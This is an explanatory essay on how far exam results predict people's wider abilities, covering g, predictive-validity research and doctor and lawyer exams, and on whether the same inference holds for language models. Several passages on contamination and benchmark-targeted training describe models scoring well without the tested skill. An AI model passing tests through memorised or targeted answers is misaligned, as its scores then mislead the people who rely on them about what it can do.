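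Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that $g$ need not exist. He thought the mind had many small processes, which he called bonds, and that each test drew on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 bonds, people's strengths in them are unrelated, and each test uses a random 50. Any two tests will then share about 25 bonds, and their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. This is nearly the same correlation as in the example with $g$, although this example includes no general ability.

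Thomson never specified what the bonds were. Kovacs and Conway have tried to fill this gap with process overlap theory, in which tests draw on some processes that handle one type of material, such as shapes or words, and on others that control attention. No single process is needed for every question, but the attention processes are used in so many tests that they act as a bottleneck. Strong spatial skills cannot make up for weak attention, so someone who is excellent at rotating shapes in her head will still get a puzzle wrong if she loses track of the question.

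Critics of Thomson's approach, including Jensen, objected that some very narrow tests depend heavily on $g$, and that some tests that obviously overlap, such as repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards, correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

They have an explanation of their own, mutualism, which they borrowed from mathematical models of ecosystems. Abilities help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. When growth stops, the level $x_i$ of each ability in their model is:

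$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $K_i$ is the level that the ability would have reached without help, and $M_{ij}$ is how much help it gets from ability $j$. Suppose that, without help, two children would both have reached 100 in reasoning, but one would have reached 100 in vocabulary and the other 60. If each ability helps the other with a strength of 0.25, the first child ends up with 133 for reasoning and the second with 123, because the second gets less help from vocabulary. Across a large group of children whose unaided levels in the two abilities are unrelated and equally varied, the abilities would correlate at about 0.47.

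One critic argued that if mutualism were true, the correlations should be weaker in young children, whereas $g$ seems stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. The dispute over $g$ is still open, and all three explanations could be partly right.

We can infer a person's other abilities from an exam result without knowing why abilities correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues show that a mutualism model in which all abilities help one another equally produces the same pattern of correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Thomson's bonds model can also produce positive correlations among all the tests. Whatever causes the correlation, an employer who knows that two tests correlate at 0.49 should expect a candidate who scored two standard deviations above average on one to score about one above average on the other.

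The cause of the correlations matters for teaching. If mutualism is right, teaching a child more words should eventually improve her reasoning, but if Spearman was right, it will do so only if it raises $g$. The cause also matters when the test-taker comes from a different group. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, points out that $g$ describes a population and may be stronger or weaker for other people and other tasks. Unless we know what produces the correlations, we can't be sure they will hold in a population that has not taken the tests.

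### Ranking people and assuming a floor

People usually infer more from an exam result than the positive manifold justifies. When a law firm hires the graduate with the best marks, the partners expect her to write better memos than the other applicants would have, and probably to learn tax law faster. They also expect her to hold a conversation with a client, remember tomorrow what the client said today, and notice when she doesn't know enough and ask somebody.

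The partners believe she will write better memos because she did better than others on the exam. Scores on different tests correlate, so she will probably do better than others elsewhere too. The strength of this inference depends on her marks. If she had come last, the partners would have expected worse memos.

They would still have expected her to remember yesterday, because nearly everyone can, including people who failed a law exam or never sat one. The partners are entitled to assume she has the abilities that practically every adult has, because she is an adult human being. Her marks add almost no evidence of those abilities. If 999 in 1,000 people who pass can remember a meeting from the day before, and 998 in 1,000 who fail can, which probably overstates the difference, then someone who passed is only a tenth of a percentage point more likely to be able to remember it than someone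 who failed.

Research on $g$ could not have discovered the floor, because correlations depend on differences between people. If Spearman had tested whether his pupils could find the way from the classroom to the dining hall, all of them would presumably have got full marks, and he could not have correlated their scores with anything. Hernández-Orallo remarks that Spearman would never have considered a mathematics test that every pupil passed. Test designers leave out such questions because they don't help to tell people apart. A battery of mental tests can therefore rank people well while omitting most of what they can do.

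The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found this gap when it looked for human tests to use on machines. Its *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that adults are rarely tested on basic skills, because those without severe disabilities hardly differ in them. Tests of these skills come mostly from research on animals, young children and patients with brain damage. Job descriptions have the same gap. In one well-known study, experts read short lists of the tasks in each occupation and judged whether machines could take it over. Révai, Staneva and Baret observe that it is unclear whether the experts considered abilities such as vision and common sense, which these lists omit because all healthy people have them.

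Cheke, Halina and Crosby, writing for the same OECD project, describe the basic abilities that adults share. Grandmasters at the world chess championship can also make coffee, find the bathroom and work the lights in their hotel rooms. Adults remember what happened, where and when. They know that objects still exist when out of sight, and babies begin to search for hidden objects at around 12 months. Adults can also tell what other people intend. For example, an office worker knows to deal with papers that a colleague put on her desk, but not with papers that fell onto it from a shelf. New employees understand this without being told, and law exams don't test it.

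People share these abilities because they have similar bodies and brains, were raised by other people, and get more practice every day. By the time a graduate sits a law exam, she has spent more than twenty years finding her way around buildings, keeping appointments and working out whether someone is annoyed with her.

Some of the knowledge people take for granted depends on where and when they grew up. Roitblat (2025) says in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that it would be absurd to estimate a child's intelligence with an English vocabulary test if the child had grown up speaking Spanish. A test question that uses a picture of a 1950s telephone would be similarly unfair to a child today. Scores on such tests can't fairly rank test-takers' intelligence because they have not had the same opportunity to learn. The child who fails the English test can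 still speak Spanish well, so the low score is not evidence that the child lacks basic language ability.

Roitblat also observes that when we give a person an intelligence test, we assume that the person has human intelligence and measure how much. That assumption is so safe that people rarely notice making it. The partners have never met a law graduate who could analyse a contract but not remember a conversation, so they have never needed to ask which of their expectations came from her marks and which from this assumption.

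### Why understanding is the easiest way to pass

Ranking and the floor would both be of little use if people could easily get high marks without the ability the exam is meant to test. Mostly they can't, because human memory is limited and the questions are new.

Multiplication is a simple example. The times tables up to 12 × 12 contain 78 different multiplications if order doesn't matter, and many children learn them by heart. Full marks on a test of those tables may show only that a child has a good memory. There are 4,095 multiplications of two-digit numbers. Hardly any child could memorise them all, but most can learn long multiplication in a few weeks. A child who gets twenty unseen two-digit questions right has almost certainly learned the method, which also works for the 405,450 multiplications of three-digit numbers that weren't on the test.

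Roitblat discusses a harder puzzle that depends on a single idea. Someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover it. They can't, because each domino covers one light and one dark square, and the missing corners were the same colour. A computer could reach the same answer by trying arrangements one by one, but a complete board has more than 12 million, too many for a person to try. Roitblat's general point is that a correct answer isn't enough to show how the test-taker got it. When the test-taker is a person, an examiner can often guess, because most other methods would take too long.

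*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) identifies a related assumption behind IQ tests, that the test-taker is not just a collection of specialised procedures for answering the usual questions. This is obviously true of people, who have to rely on more general abilities, as Chollet argued about chess.

Practice weakens this argument. Designers of intelligence tests assume that people have not rehearsed the tasks, whereas exam candidates rehearse for months. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice for the SAT, an American university entrance test, raises scores by 115 points. In the one-factor model, much of such a gain would go into the part of the score specific to the exam, so a heavily coached candidate's result overstates her other abilities. If all the candidates have had similar coaching, their ranking may hardly change, but the ranking becomes unfair when only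 some could afford coaching.

Exams also differ in how easily candidates can pass them by memorising answers. If a history exam sets the same five essay titles every year, anyone willing to learn five essays by heart can do well. Studying the period works better when the examiners choose from hundreds of possible questions and write new ones each time.

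## How well do exam results predict what people can do?

Employers who hire by test scores are predicting job performance, and researchers can check the prediction by following the people hired. A test's predictive validity is the correlation between its scores and later performance outside the test. Most of the evidence comes from tests of general ability taken by people in hundreds of occupations. The usual measure of performance is a supervisor's rating.

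For years the standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, lowered it to 0.31. Much of that drop came from a change in statistical method rather than from new data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled only studies from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.22.

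### How 0.28 became 0.51

The 1998 estimate is based on the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service evaluated in more than 700 studies. Most of these studies tested people who already had the job. For jobs of medium complexity, scores and supervisors' ratings correlated at 0.28, and two corrections raised that to 0.51.

The first correction was for inconsistent ratings, which lower a correlation as poor aim did for Spearman's two shooters. Hunter took the reliability of the ratings to be 0.60 and divided 0.28 by √0.60, which gives 0.36.

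The second correction was for range restriction. Suppose that test scores and job performance correlate at 0.5 among all the applicants for a job, and the firm hires the half with the best scores. Among the people it hires, the correlation will be only about 0.33, because their scores vary less. The firm wants to know the correlation among applicants, since it has to choose among them, but it can measure only the correlation among employees, since the people it rejected never did the job. A standard formula estimates the correlation among applicants from the one among employees if you know how much the spread of scores has shrunk (in this example, by 40%). Hunter estimated that scores were 1.5 times as spread out among applicants as among employees, and correcting for this raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.51.

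Sackett and colleagues objected that most of these employees had not got their jobs through the test. If a firm hires the better half of its applicants by interview, and interview results correlate with test scores at 0.5, the spread of test scores among those hired is only about 8% smaller than among all applicants. Hunter's figure would be justified only if the employers' original hiring methods correlated with the test at 0.8 or more, and Sackett and colleagues found no two different kinds of selection method that correlated much above 0.5. They dropped the second correction, added other studies and got an estimate of 0.31.

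Other specialists disagreed. In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) point out that Hunter took the spread from the test's manual, which gives it for every sample, rather than guessing it. He then compared those figures with the whole working population. Employees in the same job were more alike than workers in general, and hiring is only one possible reason, since people also move towards work that suits them and leave work that doesn't. Hunter, Schmidt and Le had argued in 2006 that the earlier estimates were about 25% too low. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett's group replied that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists, but that most studies don't record how the employees got their jobs.

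Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, help to explain why both sides have a case. They analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found a steep decline. At the extremes, test scores accounted for 42.3% of the variation in performance in the old data and 2.6% in the recent data (correlations of about 0.65 and 0.16). They attribute the decline to education, because employers now filter applicants by degree and those who remain are already similar in ability before anyone tests them. If so, general ability probably matters more across the whole population than the 0.22 estimate implies, but the lower estimates are the better guide for an employer choosing among graduates.

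The 2023 estimate has critics. Sackett and colleagues suggest that ability predicts less than it used to because there are fewer manufacturing jobs and more teamwork, so supervisors now judge people on more than the quality and quantity of their output. Ones and Viswesvaran think that modern jobs demand more thinking. They also suspect, from an early version of the analysis, that the recent studies are unrepresentative, because by 2000 most specialists considered the matter settled and surprising results were the ones worth publishing. The dispute continued in 2025 with *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues), which Ones and Viswesvaran co-wrote.

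### From a correlation to odds

A correlation of 0.22 or 0.51 is hard to picture. It is easier to take two people at random and ask how often the one with the higher score will also do the job better. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the probability for a correlation $r$ is:

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Test | Correlation with job performance | Chance that the higher scorer does the job better |
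|---|---|---|
| None (toss a coin) | 0 | 50% |
| General ability, 2023 estimate | 0.22 | 57% |
| General ability, 2022 estimate | 0.31 | 60% |
| Job knowledge, 2022 estimate | 0.40 | 63% |
| Structured interview, 2022 estimate | 0.42 | 64% |
| General ability, 1998 estimate | 0.51 | 67% |

Even at the 1998 estimate, an employer would choose the wrong person a third of the time. Large gaps in scores are more informative. At a correlation of 0.22, someone who scores two standard deviations above average will outperform someone who scores two below it about 74% of the time.

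Tests with content from the job itself predict performance better than general ability tests do in recent estimates. The figure for job knowledge tests comes from studies in which the knowledge was relevant to the job. Other studies used mismatched tests, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers. Before any correction, relevant tests correlated with performance at 0.31, compared with 0.22 for all the tests together. Professional exams mostly test relevant knowledge, so they should predict performance somewhat better than a general ability test.

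Exams are also limited, whatever their questions, because candidates try as hard as they can for a few hours, whereas a job goes on for years. In the 1980s the US Army had soldiers do tasks such as fixing a broken radio while an observer ticked off each step. Sackett and colleagues expect ability to predict performance on such tasks better than it predicts an ordinary month's work, which also depends on how much effort someone usually makes.

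### Doctors and lawyers

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States through 455,120 hospitalisations. The patients' median age was 79, and 3.5% of them died within seven days. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients. Doctors in the top quarter on the certification exam had a seven-day death rate 8% lower in relative terms than doctors in the bottom quarter, or about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospitalisations. The top quarter also had fewer patients readmitted within a week, but there was no difference in readmissions by 30 days.

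Supervisors had also rated these doctors at the end of their training, and the ratings had no detectable relationship with deaths or readmissions. This was true even of the rating for medical knowledge, which is what the exam tests.

Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs the exam, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025), a study of the separate exams that doctors need for a licence, also came from the organisation responsible for the scores. It covered 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania and found that the odds of dying in hospital were 6% lower for each additional standard deviation in the doctor's score. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality, so no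 exam could have predicted much of it. Patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying, the same difference as for three standard deviations of exam score.

Exams seem to predict lawyers' performance much less well. *Putting the Bar to the Test*, by Scott, Goggin and colleagues, compared the bar exam scores of 524 recently licensed lawyers in Nevada with ratings of 26 skills by supervisors, colleagues and judges. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher were rated about 2% higher by supervisors and 4% higher by judges, but no differently by colleagues. About half of the 84 lawyers who had failed at the first attempt were rated average or better. Two members of the team called the relationship between the multiple-choice scores and the ratings "negligible, although positive" in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023). Nevada has since decided to replace the national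 multiple-choice exam from February 2027 and will require 60 hours of supervised practice, according to UC Law SF.

"Negligible" may be too strong a word for the link between exam results and ratings. Nearly all the ratings fell between 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, which left little room for differences, and the lawyers had nominated their own raters. First-time results accounted for up to 12% of the variation in ratings, depending on who was rating. Twelve percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which would be higher than the 2022 estimate for general ability tests.

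If supervisors' ratings miss differences between doctors that show up in patient deaths, they may also miss differences between lawyers. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* describes a similar split in family medicine, where licensing scores predicted later exam scores but not supervisors' ratings. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that supervisors' ratings of professionalism and communication did predict what patients later thought of their doctors. But ratings seem to reflect how someone deals with people more than whether the treatment was right. This is also a problem for the estimates of job performance, most of which depend on supervisors' ratings. The correction for unreliable ratings allows for random mistakes, but not for a supervisor who consistently gives high marks to pleasant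 colleagues.

Some researchers have used professional discipline instead of ratings. Kinsler's study of Tennessee lawyers, summarised on the law blog Excess of Democracy, found that the more attempts lawyers had needed to pass the bar exam, the more likely they were to face discipline, including for incompetence. Anderson and Muller found that lawyers in California with lower bar exam scores were also more likely to be disciplined. Scott and colleagues reply that discipline is too rare to be a good measure, since only about a quarter of 1% of American lawyers were disciplined in 2019. Discipline also often concerns failures the exam doesn't test, such as not keeping clients informed.

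The evidence from both professions is consistent with a small positive relationship between exam results and performance. The evidence is clearer for doctors, partly because Gray and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of cases and an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

### Higher marks without more ability

These correlations are averages, so they hide cases in which a mark predicts much less than usual, most often because of coaching. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman argue in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that the bar exam favours candidates who can pay for a commercial course and study full time for eight to ten weeks. Candidates spend some of that time learning law, and the rest on skills that won't help a client, namely pacing themselves, spotting the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and guessing which topics will come up.

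Teachers can raise a whole school's scores by preparing pupils for a particular test, even if the pupils learn little more about the subject. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, calls this score inflation. He and his colleagues studied an American school district where mathematics scores fell when a new test replaced the old one, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got used to it. When the researchers gave the old test to pupils after the recovery, those pupils did much worse than earlier pupils had. The recovery mostly reflected preparation for the new test, and pupils' mathematical ability had hardly changed.

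Leaked questions can turn a fail into a pass. Say that an exam has 100 questions and a pass mark of 60, and that a candidate knows the answers to half of them. She should get 50. If she has seen 30 of the questions in advance and learned the answers, she can expect those 30 marks plus half of the other 70, which makes 65. (A language model has the same advantage if its training data contain the test.)

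Even honest practice in one skill seems to do little to improve others. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, two psychologists, reviewed experiments on whether training in chess, music or working memory improves other abilities, such as mathematics or reasoning. The gains were small, and in the experiments with the best control groups they were close to zero. This is compatible with the positive manifold, the tendency of people who are good at one thing to be good at others, because the positive manifold concerns differences between people, not the effects of training. A child who learns chess quickly will probably learn algebra quickly too, but a year of chess lessons will improve her chess without doing much for her algebra. A high mark that comes from narrow training is therefore a poor guide to anything else. The finding is also some evidence against mutualism, the theory that growth in one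 ability helps others to grow, although that theory is about years of childhood development and most of these experiments were short.

### Comparing people who have all qualified

The doctors in Gray's study had all completed their hospital training, and the lawyers in Nevada all had a licence, including the 84 who had failed the first time. This is range restriction again, and nobody can fully correct it here. People who never qualify don't treat patients or represent clients, so neither study could measure how well they would have done.

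An article in The Bar Examiner explains that licensing exams check for essential knowledge, without which a lawyer would put clients at risk, but don't guarantee success in practice. They aren't meant to rank candidates, so an exam could do its job perfectly and still not predict who will be the better lawyer. Similarly, the eyesight test that airline pilots have to pass would still be useful even if those with the sharpest eyes flew no better than the rest.

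When a law firm hires someone who has passed her law exams, her exact mark is modest evidence that she will do better than a qualified colleague with a lower mark. The pass is better evidence that she knows some law. Much of the partners' confidence in her comes from the basic abilities that nearly all adults share.

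## What would have to hold for the same inference to work for a language model?

Suppose the law firm also tries a language model that got the same bar exam mark as its new graduate. The partners trusted the graduate because few people can get that mark without knowing law, and because nearly all adults can do things like remember yesterday's meeting. These are facts about people, so the partners need to find out whether they are also true of the model.

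In *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney accept that passing the bar exam predicts competence as a lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. They argue that a model's pass shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, and that for AI the exam measures only performance on the exam. They call it a category error to conclude from a pass that the model has become more like a person, and compare this to concluding that a calculator understands mathematics.

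That last claim goes further than their argument supports. It would be true if nothing carried over from a model's exam answers to other work, and only research can show whether anything does. Other researchers have stated more exactly what must be true for the exam inference to work.

### A heart-rate monitor on a robot arm

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, imagine someone strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may well display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that it had died. They argue that human tests have the same problem when the test-taker is a language model. For a single question, they write the relationship between score and ability as:

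$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\, \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

- $X_i$ is the score on question $i$.
- $\xi$ is the ability that the test's designers want to measure.
- $\lambda_i$ is the question's loading, as in Spearman's one-factor model: how much the score rises when the ability does.
- $\alpha_i$ is the score to expect from someone at the zero point of the ability scale, usually the average person. Easy questions have a high $\alpha_i$.
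- $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else, including luck.

Designers estimate $\alpha_i$ and $\lambda_i$ from the answers of a large sample of people. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to the ability in the same way in two groups, so that the same values fit both. Sühr and colleagues use a more general definition, which the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993:

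$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $F$ is the distribution of scores, $y$ is a level of ability and $g$ is membership of a group. Invariance means that test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. One group can still have higher ability than the other on average. Invariance fails if, for example, a mathematics test has wordy questions, because people who are still learning the language will get lower marks than native speakers with the same mathematical ability.

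The marking would not reveal this. A marker compares answers with a key and adds up the points, which works whatever produced the answers. A meaningless score can also look normal, for example on a personality questionnaire. These questionnaires typically ask for agreement on a scale from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring for some statements, so that agreeing with "is quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. If half the statements are reversed, someone who ticks 4 every time without reading gets an average of 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this person would appear to have an ordinary personality.

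Some language models do answer roughly like this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. The usual check for consistency among a questionnaire's items could still give good results.

Sühr and colleagues compared loadings between people and GPT-4 for the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people the loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variation in answers. Over 100 runs of GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. This is a single statement from a personality test, and Sühr and colleagues admit that 100 runs of one model are a questionable substitute for 100 people.

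Exams have right answers, so invariance might be more likely to hold for them. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tested this on two real exams, a chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken and the quantitative section of a university entrance exam. They had six chatbots take each exam 20 times. For every question, they compared people and chatbots that had done equally well on the rest of the exam. If invariance held, the two groups would also do about equally well on that question.

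Their preferred method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. The chemistry totals gave little hint of this, since students averaged 71% and chatbots 76%. The differences on some of the flagged questions were very large:

| What the chemistry question involved | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whether total mass changes in an experiment | 48% | 98% |
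| Following a solution's concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| Interpreting diagrams or symbols for particles in a solution | 92% | 48% |
| Seeing what "measured under the same conditions" implies about gases | 78% | 37% |

The study covered only two exams and pooled older chatbots with much stronger newer ones, which may have seen some of the questions in training. Even so, the same total score clearly meant different things for a student and a chatbot.

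Invariance also implies that questions should have the same order of difficulty in both groups. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated 21 models as a class of students and compared the questions they got wrong with the ones real students had found hard. The correlation was 0.39 for SAT mathematics questions and 0.13 for the US medical licensing exam. The medical correlation was low partly because the questions were too easy for the models. For three-quarters of those questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly, which left little variation in difficulty to compare with the students' results.

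*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) partly avoided this problem by using the probability that each of 18 models assigned to the correct answer. The best match was on reading questions for intermediate learners of English, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.56. On some history questions for ten-year-olds, some models assigned a *higher* probability to the correct answer when children found the question harder.

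### Haikus and keystones

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the mistakes people make. A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single example is enough to reveal the mistake. People could in principle misunderstand the haiku in countless ways, but they do so in only a few, so a short test can catch all of them.

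Mancoridis and colleagues turn this into a set of definitions:

- An *interpretation*, $f$, is a rule that sorts every relevant text into valid and invalid. For the haiku, it gives a yes or no for every possible poem. Exactly one interpretation, $f^*$, is correct.
- $F_h$ is the set of all the interpretations that people might hold, including the correct one.
- $F_l$ is the set of all the interpretations that a language model might have.
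- A *keystone*, $S$, is a small set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if her interpretation is $f^*$. It contains no question that could be left out.
- A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers every question in a keystone correctly although its interpretation is not $f^*$. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that gave the illusion of a real settlement.

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways: correctly, as a 5-8-5 poem, or as any three-line poem. An examiner shows them a 5-8-5 poem and asks whether it is a haiku. Only the people with the correct interpretation say no, so this one question is a keystone.

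Suppose that a model applies the right rule, except that it miscounts the syllables in any line containing a numeral. The examiner's poem has no numerals, so the model correctly rejects it and passes. It then rejects a valid haiku containing the phrase "7 geese". The examiner had no reason to test for this mistake because nobody in the class makes it.

Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are valid tests for models if $F_l = F_h$. If a model answers every question in $S$ correctly, its interpretation $f$ belongs to $F_l$ and, because the two sets are equal, also to $F_h$. By the definition of a keystone, $f^*$ is the only interpretation in $F_h$ that gets all of $S$ right. So $f = f^*$, and the model has understood the concept.

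The proof uses the equality only to place $f$ in $F_h$, so it is enough for $F_l$ to lie inside $F_h$. Models may be free of some human misunderstandings, provided they have none that people don't have. For the inference to work with a particular keystone, models can even have misunderstandings that no person shares, as long as each one leads to a wrong answer somewhere in that keystone.

Taken literally, these definitions are too strict. An experienced poet who once miscounts a line disagrees with $f^*$ about at least one poem. If slips like hers count as interpretations, $F_h$ becomes enormous and no short exam is a keystone even for people. The framework works only if we ignore slips, in models as well as in people. People could disagree about whether a model that makes mistakes with numerals has misunderstood the haiku or just slipped.

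Nobody has a complete list of human misunderstandings either, so teachers have to judge from experience which questions form a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues mostly use definitions, but they acknowledge that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it until she has applied it a few times.

A model with potemkin understanding that gets 95% on a random sample of school exam questions should still get about 95% on other questions from the same pool. But its mark may not predict how well it does on other kinds of task. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues measured such failures and found them in every model they tested.

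### Knowing that a person gave the answer

Chen and his co-authors, who argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived, say that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied, in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that we never go by behaviour alone. When a person answers a question, our evidence also includes our knowledge that the answer came from a human being, and often that she had no phone to help her.

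Maudlin compares it to shopping for fruit. A customer can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree. If she learned that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit, and that the shop might stock some of it, a glance would no longer be enough, even though the apple would look exactly the same.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this can matter:

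$$P(\text{skill} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{skill})\, P(\text{skill})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{skill})\, P(\text{skill}) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no skill})\, P(\text{no skill})}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a test-taker who passed has the skill. The table uses invented numbers for a person and a model taking the same exam.

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
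| Chance of having the skill, before the exam | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of passing with the skill | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of passing without the skill | 5% | 60% |
| **Chance of having the skill, after a pass** | **95%** | **60%** |

For the person, the calculation is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. For the model, it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. The two calculations differ only in how often test-takers without the skill pass.

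In people, several good marks are much better evidence than one. In this example, four passes would raise the probability that the model has the skill to about 84% if each pass were independent evidence. But a model that passed the first exam without the skill, because its training covered many similar questions, would probably pass the next three for the same reason, so the extra passes would add very little evidence.

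Maudlin makes a stronger claim in reply to another commenter. He says that no performance, however good, would persuade him that a machine was intelligent, because a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent at all. He accepts that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but says this doesn't affect his conceptual point. The table's size does affect the probabilities, because a table that could not exist cannot be the reason a real model passed. Anyone who doubts the conceptual point can still accept the argument about evidence, which is what matters to an employer.

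Measurement invariance, keystones and Maudlin's argument all concern how often test-takers pass an exam without the skill it tests. Meredith's definition of invariance requires equally able test-takers to have the same chance of passing. If invariance held between people and models, the second and third rows of the table would therefore be the same for both, and a pass would be equally strong evidence of the skill in both. A keystone is an exam that no person passes without the skill, so the third row is 0% for people. A model with potemkin understanding has passed such an exam without the skill.

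The partners don't need full invariance, however, because they are worried about marks that are too high. Chatbots did worse than equally strong students on the chemistry question about particles in a solution, which breaks invariance, but questions like that make a chatbot's mark too low.

Invariance would also only let the partners infer the skill from the mark. They want to know about other abilities as well, so the skill would have to correlate with those abilities among models, as it does among people. For the basic abilities that all adults share, the partners can rely on the prior probability in Bayes' rule. Before they see the graduate's mark, they could put the probability that she can remember yesterday's meeting at about 99.9%. They have no such figure for a model. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

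### How a model could pass without the skill

People can rarely pass a well-designed exam by memory alone, because they can't memorise enough. Someone who read 300 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 70 years would get through about 3.7 billion words. Developers train large models on trillions of words. That training data could therefore contain close variants of most exam questions, including questions that examiners believe are new.

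Some exams also depend on human limits. The AIME, an American mathematics competition often used in benchmarks, does not allow calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a good AIME result would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Larger numbers would make no difference to a person with a calculator.

Developers also train models with particular tests in mind, which Riemer and Peter compare to cramming. They argue that people at least gain understanding from studying for an exam, whereas a model gets better only at the test. That contrast is too sharp, because Koretz found that pupils' scores could recover after a change of test without much improvement in their mathematics, and training a model on exam questions might improve it at related work. Pupils and models more likely differ in degree, since a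 developer can prepare a model for a test on a scale that no pupil could match.

A benchmark can lose its value even if no developer trains on its questions. Bean and colleagues explain that researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark and drop the others, so after a few years the remaining techniques suit that benchmark especially well. Models scored significantly lower on newly written questions of the same kind as those in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason.

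On the other hand, models learn from what people write, so they might pick up human misunderstandings and very few others. In that case $F_l$ would lie mostly inside $F_h$, and exams would work well. The evidence is mixed. Zeinfeld and colleagues cite an earlier study that found moderate agreement between the mistakes of models and students. But in their own chemistry test, the chatbots avoided wrong answers designed to attract students with common misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms.

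Avoiding those traps could mean that the chatbots understood the chemistry, but the traps would not have caught a chatbot that misunderstood it in some other way.

### Testing the conditions

The exam inference is unsupported for a language model until someone checks the conditions, but a model with good marks may still have the skill. The model in the invented example is more likely than not to have it.

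Researchers can check whether these conditions hold. To estimate the 60% in the example, they could find models that fail at practical legal work and see how many pass the bar exam. They could also write a new exam after the models' training has finished. If only 5% of the models without the skill passed the new exam, passing it would be as good evidence of the skill in a model as it is in a person. Maudlin's argument allows for this, since he advises using everything we know about where an answer came from.

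Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, made this kind of comparison for tests of sexism, racism and morality. They gave the human questionnaires to 17 models, then gave each model related practical tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and the researchers counted words that reflect gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in race. The questionnaire scores stayed fairly stable when the researchers reworded the statements, but they did not match what the models did in the tasks, and in some cases the models with lower scores for sexism or racism showed more of it. Researchers could compare exam marks with practical work in the same way, although exams differ from attitude questionnaires, where a test-taker can give whichever answer looks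 best.

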